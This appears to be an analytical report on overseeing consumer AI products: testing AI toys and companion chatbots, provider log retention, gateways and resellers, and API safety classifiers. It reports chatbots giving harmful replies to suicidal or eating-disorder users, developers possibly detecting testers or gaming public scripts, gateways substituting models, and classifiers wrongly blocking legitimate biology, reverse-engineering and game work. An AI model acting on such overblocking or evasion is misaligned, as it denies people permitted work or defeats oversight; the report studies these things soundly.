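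Miko's chief growth officer said the company could not reproduce any of the reported behaviour, according to *AI toys too risky for young kids, say experts* (2026). That failure is weak evidence against the test, because if the robot suggests the roof one time in 20, a company that asks five times has a 77% chance of never hearing it. Miko may also have changed the software in the meantime. It would help if testers published the exact wording, date and number of attempts for each example.

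Questions designed to trip up a toy are a fair test because children ask them too. In *If My Toy Could Talk*, 19 of 68 children told the toy something false to see whether it would go along. The children in *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) moved from quizzing a toy to teasing it and pushing it to its limits. A fixed script is less realistic, because children often base their next question on the toy's last answer. For example, one child told a toy polar bear to fly after it proposed a game called "Fly with Me".

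Common Sense Media's three toys and the seven in PIRG's 2026 tests are also only a small share of the dozens on sale.

### Longer conversations

Some faults, like the weakening filters in PIRG's toy tests, appear only in long conversations, and single-question tests can't find them. These conversations take testers a lot of time, so some researchers now use a language model to play the customer.

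Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, opened paid accounts on the companion app Replika for nine fictional users. Most had conditions such as depression or an eating disorder, and a clinical psychologist helped choose their descriptions. Each user began with about 40 exchanges of small talk, because companion apps often behave differently on a new account. The conversations then turned to risky subjects, covering 25 scenarios in all. A second model scored how well each message fitted the character, and messages that scored too low were rewritten.

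Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 15.2% were harmful. When one user felt guilty about eating and planned to go without food the next day, Replika promised to support them. The rate ranged from zero in the scenarios about anxiety to 62.5% in two scenarios about eating disorders, so the average depends heavily on the choice of scenarios. In the same test, 35.7% of Character.AI's replies were harmful.

The AI judge was a weak point in this study as well. GPT-5 agreed with human labels on 86.8% of 250 exchanges, so its error rate of 13.2% was nearly as large as the 15.2% rate of harmful replies it measured. The true rate would be about 2% if all the errors were false alarms and about 28% if they were all misses, and is presumably somewhere in between. For rare faults, separate counts of a judge's false alarms and misses are much more informative than its overall accuracy.

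Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more systematic test in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. The team, from Singapore's media regulator and the research organisation FAR.AI, tested Replika, three characters on Character.AI and four general assistants through their public interfaces. A language model played six users in suicidal crisis, each at two stages (thinking about suicide and planning it). The team ran every combination of chatbot, user and stage ten times, which made 960 conversations of 20 turns each. GPT-5.4 checked every reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour.

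Even the two safest assistants gave at least one harmful reply in nearly half of their conversations (48.3% for GPT-5.5 and 46.7% for Claude Sonnet 5). Under a one-violation rule like the one for the custom GPTs, these conversations would count the same as the worst ones. The researchers therefore also counted conversations with five or more instances of harmful behaviour. These made up 10.0% of conversations for Claude Sonnet 5 and 16.7% for GPT-5.5, compared with 76.7% for Replika and between 85.0% and 92.5% for the Character.AI characters.

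Counting repeated harm also makes the result less sensitive to the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged 2.5% of replies would raise at least one false alarm in 40% of 20-turn conversations, but would hardly ever raise five in the same conversation. The real error rate is unknown because the six experts who reviewed the study checked its definitions of harm, not the judge's verdicts.

When users moved from thinking about suicide to planning it, the share of conversations with five or more instances fell from 23.3% to 10.0% for GPT-5.5 and rose from 65% to 100% for Grok 4.3. A test with only the milder conversations would have understated the gap between the two models by more than half.

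### Age settings and updates

It makes sense to run the same script on accounts set to several ages, because a product may apply different filters depending on the age a customer gives at sign-up. An adult account may reveal little about what a child would hear on a child's account, but it is still worth testing because a child may borrow a parent's. The age on the box isn't a reliable guide to which account to test, since Common Sense Media found toys labeled 13+ whose advertising featured children aged 3 to 8.

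Some features can be tested only with more than one account. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes how Common Sense Media checked whether ChatGPT would warn parents about a child in danger. A tester posing as a 13-year-old, on an account linked to a parent's, spent 15 minutes talking about harming herself. Another conversation lasted 30 minutes, and some lasted an hour. No alert reached the parent accounts.

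The team sent its prompts before and after OpenAI introduced the teen mode in August 2026, which is a good way to measure the effect of an update. But testers often don't know when an update has happened. Liao and colleagues point out that companion apps and their models change without public version numbers, so their results describe only the period of the test. Small changes are also hard to detect. If bad answers fall from 20% to 10% after an update, testers need about 200 answers from before it and 200 from after it to distinguish the drop from chance by the usual statistical standards.

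### Developers who recognise testers

A developer with something to hide could try to identify testers and give them a safer product. Volkswagen did the equivalent with software that detected emissions tests on its diesel cars and cut pollution during them. A tester's account tends to be new, contain little everyday conversation and raise one forbidden subject after another, often at the regular pace of a program. The developer could easily send such accounts to a more cautious model. None of these research teams reported catching a developer doing this, but it would be hard to detect. Custom GPTs were probably less prone to this than most products, because their builders couldn't read the conversations.

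A developer can also wait until the scripts are public, then fix the product's answers to those exact questions and change nothing else. A tester who plans to test the product again should therefore keep some questions unpublished. Liao and colleagues restrict their dataset to verified researchers, though their reason is its sensitive content.

Testers can also make themselves harder to spot by buying from ordinary shops, spreading their sessions over several weeks and mixing forbidden requests into everyday talk. Juneja and Lomidze made small talk and staggered their sessions, which probably made them harder to spot, although they did both for other reasons. The best check would be to compare the answers testers received with those real customers received, but the real customers' conversations are on the developer's servers and perhaps in the model provider's logs.

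## What model providers' usage records show and miss

A model provider processes every request customers send to its own API, so its records cover far more conversations than testers could hold. But the provider usually deletes the text within a month or two, and the account details it may keep longer often don't identify the product. When a developer buys access through another company, the provider may have no record of the product.

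### Account data and conversation text

OpenAI divides data about its API customers into customer content, which includes the requests and answers, and system data, which includes account details, billing information, usage statistics and support requests. Providers usually charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, so they have to count the tokens each account uses on each model. The system data for a talking toy rabbit might consist of a company name, a credit card, the name of a cheap model and a record of a few thousand short requests a day.

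The developer's standing instructions can be much more informative if they describe the product. But they are part of the request, so the provider normally deletes them on the same schedule as the child's questions.

Developers often give the model a schema, a form to fill in so that their software can read the answer. OpenAI counts the schema as system data, so it may be kept longer than other clues to what the product does. A schema with fields named "child's age" and "bedtime story" would reveal the product's purpose.

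OpenAI keeps no abuse-monitoring logs of speech transcription requests, but by default it keeps logs of chat and text-to-speech requests for up to 30 days. If a toymaker used OpenAI to transcribe a child's speech, write a reply and turn that reply into speech, OpenAI would not log the child's recording, but the child's transcribed words would appear in the log of the chat request.

### Turning records into warning signs

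A provider's usage statistics are totals of requests and tokens for each account, model and day. The provider can compare each account's usage with its past usage. In the three invented examples below, each account grew from 2,000 to 30,000 requests a day in the same week.

| Account | Standing instructions after the growth | Busiest hours | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The same as before | 3 p.m. to 7 p.m. | A toy sold well at Christmas |
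| B | Hundreds of different sets | All day | The developer has started reselling access |
| C | None | 2 a.m. to 5 a.m. | Somebody has stolen the account's key |

An alarm for sudden growth would flag all three accounts, and only the instructions and the hours suggest which one needs attention. The provider would still have to ask, because Account B might belong to a company that lets its own customers write instructions for their chatbots, which many providers allow.

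Providers can also look for different accounts that send the same instructions. The simplest way is to turn each set of instructions into a hash, a short code that is always the same for the same text, and list the accounts whose codes match. A match might mean that a developer the provider had banned has come back under another name, or that two developers copied the same tutorial. Changing a single character changes the hash, so a provider that expects evasion has to compare wording or meaning, which takes more computing and requires the text itself.

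The timing of requests may help a provider infer who uses a product. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) found that people using its chat products ask for recipes 2.3 times as often at 6 p.m. as on average. Personal use also rose at weekends, including in API traffic. An account that is busy after school and on Saturday mornings but almost unused during school hours might well serve children. This pattern would be weak grounds for closing the account, but the provider would have good reason to ask the developer what it sells.

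Some misuse can't be detected from any single request. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, and that stolen customer credentials are hard to detect without watching for abnormal traffic. It concludes that a provider has to store data for a meaningful period instead of just checking each exchange and discarding it.

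### How long providers keep the text

By default, OpenAI keeps requests and answers in its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if needed to meet legal duties or prevent harm. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same limit for ordinary API traffic. If Anthropic's classifiers flag a conversation as a breach of its usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. Google's *Additional usage policies* state that the company keeps Gemini API prompts, any added context, and answers for 55 days.

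Anthropic's pages are slightly inconsistent about data retention. Its *API and data retention* says the company doesn't retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models, so the 30-day figure is best read as a maximum.

Whether a provider keeps logs for 30 or 55 days can affect what it learns about a fault. Suppose a toy starts giving dangerous advice on 1 March and the provider hears about it on 15 April. A 30-day log goes back only to 16 March, so records from the first two weeks are gone unless a classifier flagged them. A 55-day log goes back to 19 February and includes the last days before the fault appeared, which might help show what changed.

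Customers can also apply for zero data retention. The terms differ more than the shared name suggests.

| Provider | Ordinary API text | Under zero data retention | What the provider may still keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days | No customer content in the abuse-monitoring logs | Images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material |
| Anthropic | Up to 30 days | No requests or answers stored once the answer has gone out | Flagged conversations, for up to two years |
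| Google | 55 days | Text, internet addresses and account IDs removed before logging | Requests that use Google Search or Maps, for 30 days |

Google's version seems to hinder later investigation the most, because it removes identifying details along with the text, though the company presumably still knows how much to bill each project.

Under zero retention, providers can still run classifiers on each request as it arrives, but they can't later search past requests for patterns that nobody had thought to look for at the time. OpenAI makes customers with zero-retention agreements responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its policies. It also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer, after written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks, and it may then keep flagged content and have people review it.

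Google has made it easier for developers to keep their own records. Its *Data logging and sharing* describes logs that are private to the developer's project and separate from the abuse-monitoring logs. For one of Google's main interfaces, this logging is on by default in projects created since 26 October 2026. A regulator investigating a toy could ask its maker for these logs, but the maker can turn logging off at any time.

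### Monitoring without keeping the data

Anthropic requires at least 30 days' data retention by default, on every platform, for its most capable models. Its *Covered Models* lists six, most recently Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. OpenAI, by contrast, said in August 2026 that it could safely offer its best models without retaining customers' data, as Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

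The two policies have since moved closer together. Both companies are introducing systems that can leave the text in storage the customer controls while automated checks look for patterns across many requests. The systems differ in who receives the alerts. Under the system described in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only its category and severity, which OpenAI can use to decide on enforcement. Anthropic's system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, sends flags directly to the customer and doesn't require review by anyone at Anthropic. Until Anthropic's system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for internal business applications.

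This makes sense for a bank. The people using the model are its own employees, and the bank wants to know if one of them, or a thief with a stolen password, is misusing it. The approach makes less sense for a product sold to the public, because the alerts would go to the developer, which has a commercial reason to ignore them. Under OpenAI's arrangement, the provider at least learns that something happened.

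Some of the customers are application developers. Cognition, which sells AI software engineers, welcomed Anthropic's system because "customer data and identities never leave our side". Cognition's customers will presumably like this, but it also means Anthropic will know less about who is using the product.

Providers could help by publishing the share of API traffic under each of these arrangements. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether zero retention is a small exception for hospitals and banks or covers a large part of all use.

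### What providers publish about API use

Anthropic has published analyses of its API traffic since September 2025, covering only the traffic that customers send directly to Anthropic. The company uses Claude to answer set questions about anonymised transcripts, such as whether a conversation was for work, coursework or personal purposes (Anthropic, 2026, January edition).

The first analysis covered what Anthropic called a large fraction of this traffic. Coding was prominent in both the API and the company's own chat product, but API customers used Claude more for coding and office administration than chat users did. Anthropic reported that by November 2025, API use had become more concentrated on the most common tasks. According to PPC Land, the March 2026 edition drew on a million conversations from the chat product and the API over one week in February. In it, Anthropic (2026) found that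 coding work was still moving from the chat product to automated use through the API.

The June edition samples conversations every day and releases monthly figures for the API. But its main analysis of what people get from Claude, such as documents, recipes or code, covers the chat products and puts the API figures in an appendix. The accompanying user survey links people's answers to their use of Anthropic's own products, not products built by other companies.

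These reports give useful information about tasks but very little about products. Conversations with a talking rabbit, for example, would be grouped with other requests for stories or small talk. Sampling can also miss small products. A product responsible for one in a million API conversations would have a 37% chance of not appearing in a random sample of a million conversations, even if the whole sample came from the API.

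Outside researchers have had even less access to API data. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic ran studies designed by three outside research groups, each on about 250,000 conversations, and gave the groups summarised results. The conversations came from Anthropic's consumer plans. According to Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the pilot excluded all data from API customers and from its Team and Enterprise plans.

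Tanjaya and Pratt, writing for the non-profit Partnership on AI, proposed a list of what companies should disclose about use:

- data on inputs and outputs
- use by country or region
- use by sector, including high-risk sectors
- use by purpose
- total time spent chatting
- information on the applications built on the model

They also suggested tools for sharing activity logs with trusted outsiders, which would allow checks that published totals don't.

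The last item on the list would do most to connect conversations with products, but it is also the one providers are least able to supply alone. Tanjaya and Pratt suggest that application developers may be best placed to collect usage information and model providers to combine and publish it. That seems right, although developers may refuse for privacy or competitive reasons. Tanjaya and Pratt also warn of "finger-pointing" as long as nobody has settled whose job it is. They found little evidence in their review of the field that providers of closed models shared usage information, and they named Anthropic's reports as an early example to build on.

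The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, rates companies on what they disclose about their models. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers added new companies and new questions, including some on usage data. That year, use after release was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, along with training data and computing power.

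### Cloud hosts

Many companies buy access to a model from the cloud service that runs their other software, and who holds the records depends on which version they buy. Amazon offers Claude through Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic processes the data much as it does for direct customers, and through Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon processes it under its own retention rules. Google Cloud also has one version that Anthropic manages and one that Google manages. Knowing that a toy uses "Claude through Amazon" therefore isn't enough to know whom to ask for the logs.

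The most capable models are again an exception, though the companies describe the exception differently. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that retained data stays with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, or with Google Cloud when customers use Amazon's Bedrock or Google's platform. But to use certain models on AWS, customers must accept a setting that instructs AWS to retain data and share it with the model's provider. To use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Google Cloud, customers must enable sharing with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Both accounts could be true if the text stays on the cloud company's servers and Anthropic's systems check it there.

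Most toys probably don't need one of these models, since a cheaper one can chat with a five-year-old well enough. For those toys, the cloud company may have the only logs besides the developer's.

### Gateways

A gateway lets developers use models from many companies through a single account. Some requests may never reach the provider that developers think they are paying for.

In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) used a tool called GateScope to test ten commercial gateways.

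1. They put 55 questions, each 12 times, to 24 models through the official APIs. The questions covered mathematics, graduate-level science, recent events and geography.
2. They reduced each answer to a set of features, such as whether it was correct, how many steps of reasoning it gave and how it was formatted.
3. They trained a classifier to recognise each model by these features. On test data its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.968 out of 1.
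4. They put the same questions to the gateways five times each and measured how many of the 275 answers per model the classifier attributed to the advertised one.

For GPT-5, the classifier recognised 97.1% of answers from the official API. Nine of the ten gateways had results for GPT-5. The best matched the official API, four scored above 90%, and three scored below 50%, with the lowest at 13.1%.

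The classifier identified 34.9% of one low-scoring gateway's answers as GPT-5, compared with 97.1% on the official API. If it worked as well on that gateway as on the API, and never mistook another model for GPT-5, then about 36% of the gateway's answers came from GPT-5 (34.9 ÷ 97.1). The true figure could be higher, because a gateway that adds its own instructions or changes the settings might make genuine answers harder to recognise. Lin and colleagues therefore describe substitution as a possibility. They also anonymised the gateways, so developers can't use the results to choose one.

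In a separate test of 25-turn conversations, the researchers gave GPT-4o a preference early on, changed it midway, and checked whether the model retained this information. All five runs through the official API passed all three checks, but only one of five runs through one gateway passed the check at turn 24. The gateway might have switched to a weaker model or dropped earlier messages to save money. If it dropped messages, the model provider's log would lack text that the developer had sent.

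Bills were mostly accurate. For GPT-4o, eight gateways charged what their published prices and reported token counts implied, one overcharged by 7.6%, and another overcharged by 62.8%. The gateway that overcharged by 62.8% scored 92.0% on GPT-5, so overcharging and substitution don't necessarily occur together. An auditor who estimated a product's use from that gateway's invoice would greatly overestimate it.

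A toymaker could therefore buy GPT-5 through a gateway in good faith, print the name on the box, and sell a toy that mostly runs on another company's model. OpenAI's logs would then contain few of the toy's conversations, and the other company would have the rest without knowing the toy existed. This might explain some of OpenAI's denials that toymakers are its customers, although no one has shown that it does.

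GateScope can't settle the matter for a finished product because it needs direct access to the gateway's API. Asking 55 exam questions through a product such as an AI plush rabbit wouldn't work nearly as well, because the instructions the product gives the model would change the length and style of every answer.

### Resellers

A reseller buys access from a provider and sells it on, sometimes as part of a larger platform. Anthropic's *Create User Profile* describes a feature that could make the final customer visible to Anthropic. A platform can register its customers and attach an ID to each request it makes for them. A profile can represent an individual user of the platform's own product, much as a safety identifier does, or a company to which the platform resells Claude.

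New profiles represent an individual user unless the platform specifies otherwise, so a careless reseller could register a toy company as one person with unusually heavy usage. A dishonest reseller could invent customers, and the provider would need outside evidence, such as a company register or the product's website, to notice.

Unauthorised resale of free access is also growing. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identified 513 open-source projects that repackage free access, 93% of them created in 2026.

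### Open-weight models

Many developers that use an open-weight model pay a hosting company for API access instead of running the model themselves. The host then has the usage records that a model provider would otherwise have, and the company that made the model may have none.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) covers this market in the last three months of 2025. The researchers work for AI Ping, a service that measures hosts and routes requests between them, and they used a sample of its logs. Of the 29 hosts AI Ping listed, 24 offered at least one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An investigator who knew that a toy ran on a DeepSeek model would still have up to 24 of these hosts to ask, and probably others, since AI Ping doesn't list every host.

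Use was much more concentrated than supply. Among the 16 model families in the published figures, the most popular received 32.0% of requests and the top five received 87.4%. Testing a few families would therefore cover most of the use in this sample. Li and colleagues note that the figures come from one service's traffic and don't measure market shares. They published only relative volumes, to protect customers' information, so readers can't tell how much traffic there was.

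Developers also kept using old versions after newer ones came out. Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was still popular, for example. The maker of a closed model can fix a fault or retire the model for everyone, but each host of an open-weight model decides when to stop offering it, and a developer with its own copy can keep using it indefinitely.

Two hosts that offer the same model may also be selling different products. Li and colleagues found that hosts differed in speed, the length of conversation they accepted, and how their software reported errors. They note that hosts may also differ in the safety measures they add and in how far they compress the model. Buying and testing a toy that runs on one host therefore doesn't fully show how the same toy would behave on another.

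Developers have good reasons to switch hosts. Li and colleagues calculated that choosing the best host for each request would cut the cost of one model by 37.8% and raise the average speed of another by about 90%, compared with using each model's official service. If a toymaker did this automatically, successive questions from the same child could go to different companies. Each request might include some of the earlier conversation, but no single host would have a complete log of what the toy had said, although the routing service might have one, depending on its retention rules.

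A developer that runs an open-weight model on its own servers doesn't need a host or a gateway. Tanjaya and Pratt found little evidence that anyone tracked or shared data on the use of open models. To investigate such a product, an investigator has to get the logs from the developer or buy the product and talk to it.

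## Automatic classifiers on API traffic

Model providers receive far more conversations than people could read, so they run classifiers on them. But the checks that OpenAI and Anthropic describe in most detail are for biology and hacking, which have little to do with most products. Also, because misuse is rare, most of the alarms can be false.

### How a classifier scores a conversation

To build a classifier, a provider writes down what counts as harmful, gathers harmful and harmless examples, and trains a model to tell them apart. Anthropic calls its written rules a constitution. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote these rules to block fewer harmless uses, asked experts to comment, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier.

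The classifier gives each text a score, and the provider acts on scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic knowingly blocks some requests that are very likely harmless and calls these its "safety margin".

A classifier can check much more than the user's latest message. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory. A web page can therefore trigger a block even if the user typed nothing unusual.

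Providers also check the model's answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal activity as it generates an answer and can stop an unsafe one partway through. OpenAI also has automated systems that look for patterns across conversations.

Running a large language model as the classifier on every answer would be expensive, so a cheaper program can screen the answers first. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight chatbot behaviours that may contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming to have emotions or presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships. A simple statistical model scored each answer and passed only the suspicious ones to a language model. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, this cut calls to the language model by 97.1%.

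### From scores to a blocked account

OpenAI publishes the steps it follows for GPT-5:

1. It sorts requests by level of risk.
2. If a developer's organisation repeatedly reaches the high levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email.
3. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to GPT-5.

OpenAI can also act against an individual end user. It may first delay an answer while it runs more checks, and withhold the answer if it fails them. If OpenAI is highly confident that the user has broken its policies, it blocks that user from its models.

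The guide doesn't specify how high a score has to be or how many high scores count as "repeatedly", so developers can't tell how close they are to a warning. The one-week waiting period gives an honest developer time to find the end user responsible, but it also applies when the developer is responsible.

OpenAI has a separate process for models it rates as High or Critical for cybersecurity. Its *Cybersecurity checks* says the company may temporarily suspend access when suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. Developers who need access back within seven days can appeal. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI may also reject individual requests, presumably because it can't study the text later.

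### Safety identifiers

OpenAI can single out an end user only if the developer sends a safety identifier with each request. *Safety best practices*, from OpenAI, suggests sending a hash of the person's username or email address, so that OpenAI doesn't learn who the person is. For visitors who haven't logged in, the developer can send a session ID.

OpenAI recommends that developers send identifiers but doesn't require it. Under the cybersecurity checks, if a developer sends them, OpenAI may block only the affected user, after human review and warnings. If the developer doesn't, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation. Suppose a toymaker sent no identifiers and one customer used its talking rabbit to ask for help with a cyberattack. Every rabbit the company had sold might stop working. OpenAI would have to choose between cutting off thousands of children and letting the misuse continue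 while the toymaker looked for the user responsible.

This gives developers a good commercial reason to send identifiers, but the identifiers don't carry over between OpenAI's APIs. A product that uses several APIs has to send the same identifier through each one, or OpenAI can't connect one person's activity across them. OpenAI also relies on developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

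Mistaken blocks can be hard to undo, because OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an individual identifier. If a toymaker gives each toy one identifier, a teenager's questions could permanently stop a younger sibling's toy rabbit from responding.

Gateways can pass user identifiers on to model providers. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, Vercel's gateway forwards a developer's identifiers to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, depending on whose model handles the request. The provider can then tell a product's users apart without learning what the product is.

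### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is misuse, and a classifier catches 95% of misuse but wrongly flags 0.5% of everything else. In a million requests, it would raise 95 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so only about 2% of its alarms would be right.

A rate of 1 in 10,000 is realistic for some kinds of harmful content. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that 8.6 of every 100,000 answers would break its harassment policy and about 70 would contain forbidden sexual content. These rates apply to ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and could be quite different for API products.

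The harassment figure also shows that automatic labels can produce far fewer false alarms than in the example. If the labelling program flagged only 8.6 answers per 100,000, it wrongly flagged at most about 0.009% of all answers, although it may have missed a lot of harassment. Cutting the example's false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.005%, without missing any more misuse, would make about two-thirds of the alarms correct.

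Counting alarms for each end user can help even more. Suppose 100,000 people each send 200 requests a month, and 100 of them are misusers who break the rules in one request out of ten. Overall, 1 request in 10,000 is still misuse. With the original classifier, an ordinary user sets off one false alarm a month on average, while a misuser sets off about 20.

| Alarms needed before the provider acts | Ordinary users affected | Misusers caught | Share of affected users who are misusers |
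|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 63,200 | 100 | 0.2% |
| 3 | about 8,000 | 100 | 1.2% |
| 5 | about 350 | 100 | 22% |
| 8 | about 1 | 100 | 99% |

The table assumes that false alarms happen at random. They are likely to cluster, because people who do unusual but legitimate work repeatedly ask the same kinds of questions. Suppose 100 of the ordinary users are security professionals, and the classifier wrongly flags a tenth of their requests. They would average 20 alarms each, the same as the misusers. With a threshold of eight, about half of the people the provider acted against would then be innocent, even though the overall false-alarm rate had barely changed.

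Counting also does little about someone who makes a single dangerous request, so providers still need to block individual requests in the most dangerous categories.

Without safety identifiers, a provider can only count alarms for the product as a whole. A product with 10,000 of these users would set off about 10,000 false alarms a month, and its ten misusers would add only 190 alarms. A provider that acted on the number of alarms alone would mostly be penalizing products for having many users.

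### What the published measurements show

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. When the classifier flagged a request, a less capable model answered instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. In a test published that month, seconds0 put 120 harmless exam questions to Fable 5, and the classifier blocked 43 (36%). It blocked every high-school biology question and 73% of the virology questions, but none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics.

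The test's author called this a misfire, but Anthropic later said it had blocked nearly all biology on purpose so that it could release the model sooner. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, reported Anthropic's own figure that fewer than 5% of sessions had a fallback. That figure is compatible with the test result because most people don't use a coding or office assistant to answer biology exam questions. The site also noted that nobody had independently evaluated the classifier.

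In August, Anthropic retrained it and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its tests. If 2% of the old version's alarms had been correct, and the new version caught as much misuse, about 13% of the new version's alarms would be correct. But Anthropic didn't say how much misuse either version missed, only that the new one still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research (work that could help or harm people). Anthropic later said the classifiers on Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

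OpenAI says the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more "potentially harmful activity" than those on earlier models. This figure has a similar gap, because it doesn't separate real attacks from false alarms and the increase may include both. OpenAI acknowledges that the stricter checks can get in the way of harmless users.

Akpinar and colleagues at Microsoft published figures for both sides of the trade-off between precision and recall. On answers that a human annotator had labelled, their two-stage system averaged 86% precision and 76% recall. It did worst on chatbots' claims to have emotions, as did the other detectors they tried.

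Its precision would probably be lower in everyday use, because the researchers chose test examples that contained plenty of the behaviours they wanted to find. The first stage passed 27% of its checks on the test set to the language model, compared with 2.9% on WildChat, which suggests that the behaviours were much rarer in ordinary conversations. Rarity lowers precision, as in the example above.

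### Blocks on reverse engineering

In autumn 2026, programmers complained that classifiers were blocking legitimate reverse engineering, which means taking software or a device apart to find out how it works. A tool called Reverse Engineer Anything had become popular with people who used the coding assistants Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex to modify devices they owned. Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, reported that one user who had worked on Samsung televisions said OpenAI had banned their account for "cyber abuse". Others reported warnings or restrictions.

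Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, replied on X that the blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries". Gogineni said OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex and was fixing the problem. Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus*, dated the reply to 26 October and found no official statement or policy change from OpenAI.

Claude Code's response to an alarm was milder. On Anthropic's newer models, it switched the conversation to an older model, Opus 4.8, which according to the documentation did not count against the account. Users reported false alarms on projects including an old video game and a 3D printer driver. Cornelißen found no reply from Anthropic specifically about reverse engineering.

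Anthropic's pages don't make it easy to predict what its classifiers will block. When Anthropic described Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, it listed malware reverse engineering among the harmless uses they were not meant to block. Anthropic later warned, on a page about its verification programme for security professionals, that classifiers may interrupt malware analysis.

The difference between the two companies' responses matters because false alarms are so common. Switching to a weaker model is an inconvenience, so a provider can reasonably do it even if most alarms are wrong. Banning an account on the same evidence seems much harder to justify without human review.

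Customers can't always tell which safeguard has stopped them. In late October, Claude Code began refusing to recreate existing games. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*, reported a complaint from a developer who builds digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the originals. The refusals came from two sentences Anthropic had added to Claude Code's instructions, not from a classifier. An Anthropic employee confirmed the addition, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning*. But Constantin also described classifiers flagging one developer's anti-cheat code and another's security review of their own game.

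Most of these complaints concern the providers' own coding assistants, and OpenAI says its safeguards for Codex differ from those for the API. But products built by other companies can have similar trouble. CloudThat described a scanning tool, Site Lens, that used Claude through Amazon. During testing, every scan switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 shortly after it started. The team first considered whether Fable 5 was unavailable, then found that the model's cybersecurity classifier had declined the request.

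Developers who use Anthropic's API have to set up this switch themselves, or their software receives a refusal. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that a developer who records only the model requested will have the wrong usage figures. A buyer who tests such a product could also attribute an answer to the wrong model.

The complaints show that wrongful blocks can lead users to move their work to models the provider can't monitor. They don't show how often wrongful blocks happen, because nobody has counted the legitimate requests that went through. *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to check his own project for security flaws, which Anthropic's policy allows. Claude Code found one flaw before the safeguards stopped the work. He finished with an open-weight model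 on a European host, where Anthropic's classifiers could not check any of the work.

### Why a classifier may miss a problem with a toy

Anthropic says that security work often differs from an attack in who is doing it and with whose permission. A request may not include either fact. Conversations with toys are hard to judge for the same reason, but the missing facts are the user's age and the kind of product.

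A classifier cannot distinguish a talking plush panda's explanation of how to light a match from the same explanation given to a camper unless the developer's instructions mention a toy or a child.

Such an answer also falls outside OpenAI's published criteria for blocking users. OpenAI's guide says it may currently block safety identifiers over risky or suspicious biology or chemical activity, and its newer checks add cybersecurity. A toy that teaches a child to light matches wouldn't fall under any of these three subjects, though OpenAI has policies on other harms and may check API traffic for them too.

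On ChatGPT, OpenAI gives extra protection from sexual content and gore to users it believes may be under 18. With an API product, the account belongs to the toymaker, so OpenAI has much less information for judging a user's age. It leaves much of the screening to developers, who can use its free Moderation API to check text and images for harmful content. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* warns that this tool is no substitute for dedicated detection of child sexual abuse material. The Moderation API's category for sexual content involving minors works only on text.

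OpenAI does monitor some products for a different kind of fault, in which an AI agent does something its user didn't ask for, such as deleting data. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* says that this covers requests sent through its Responses API but not its Chat Completions API, so a developer's choice of API can determine whether this monitoring happens. The checks also run in the background, so the agent may have deleted the data before a check raises an alarm.

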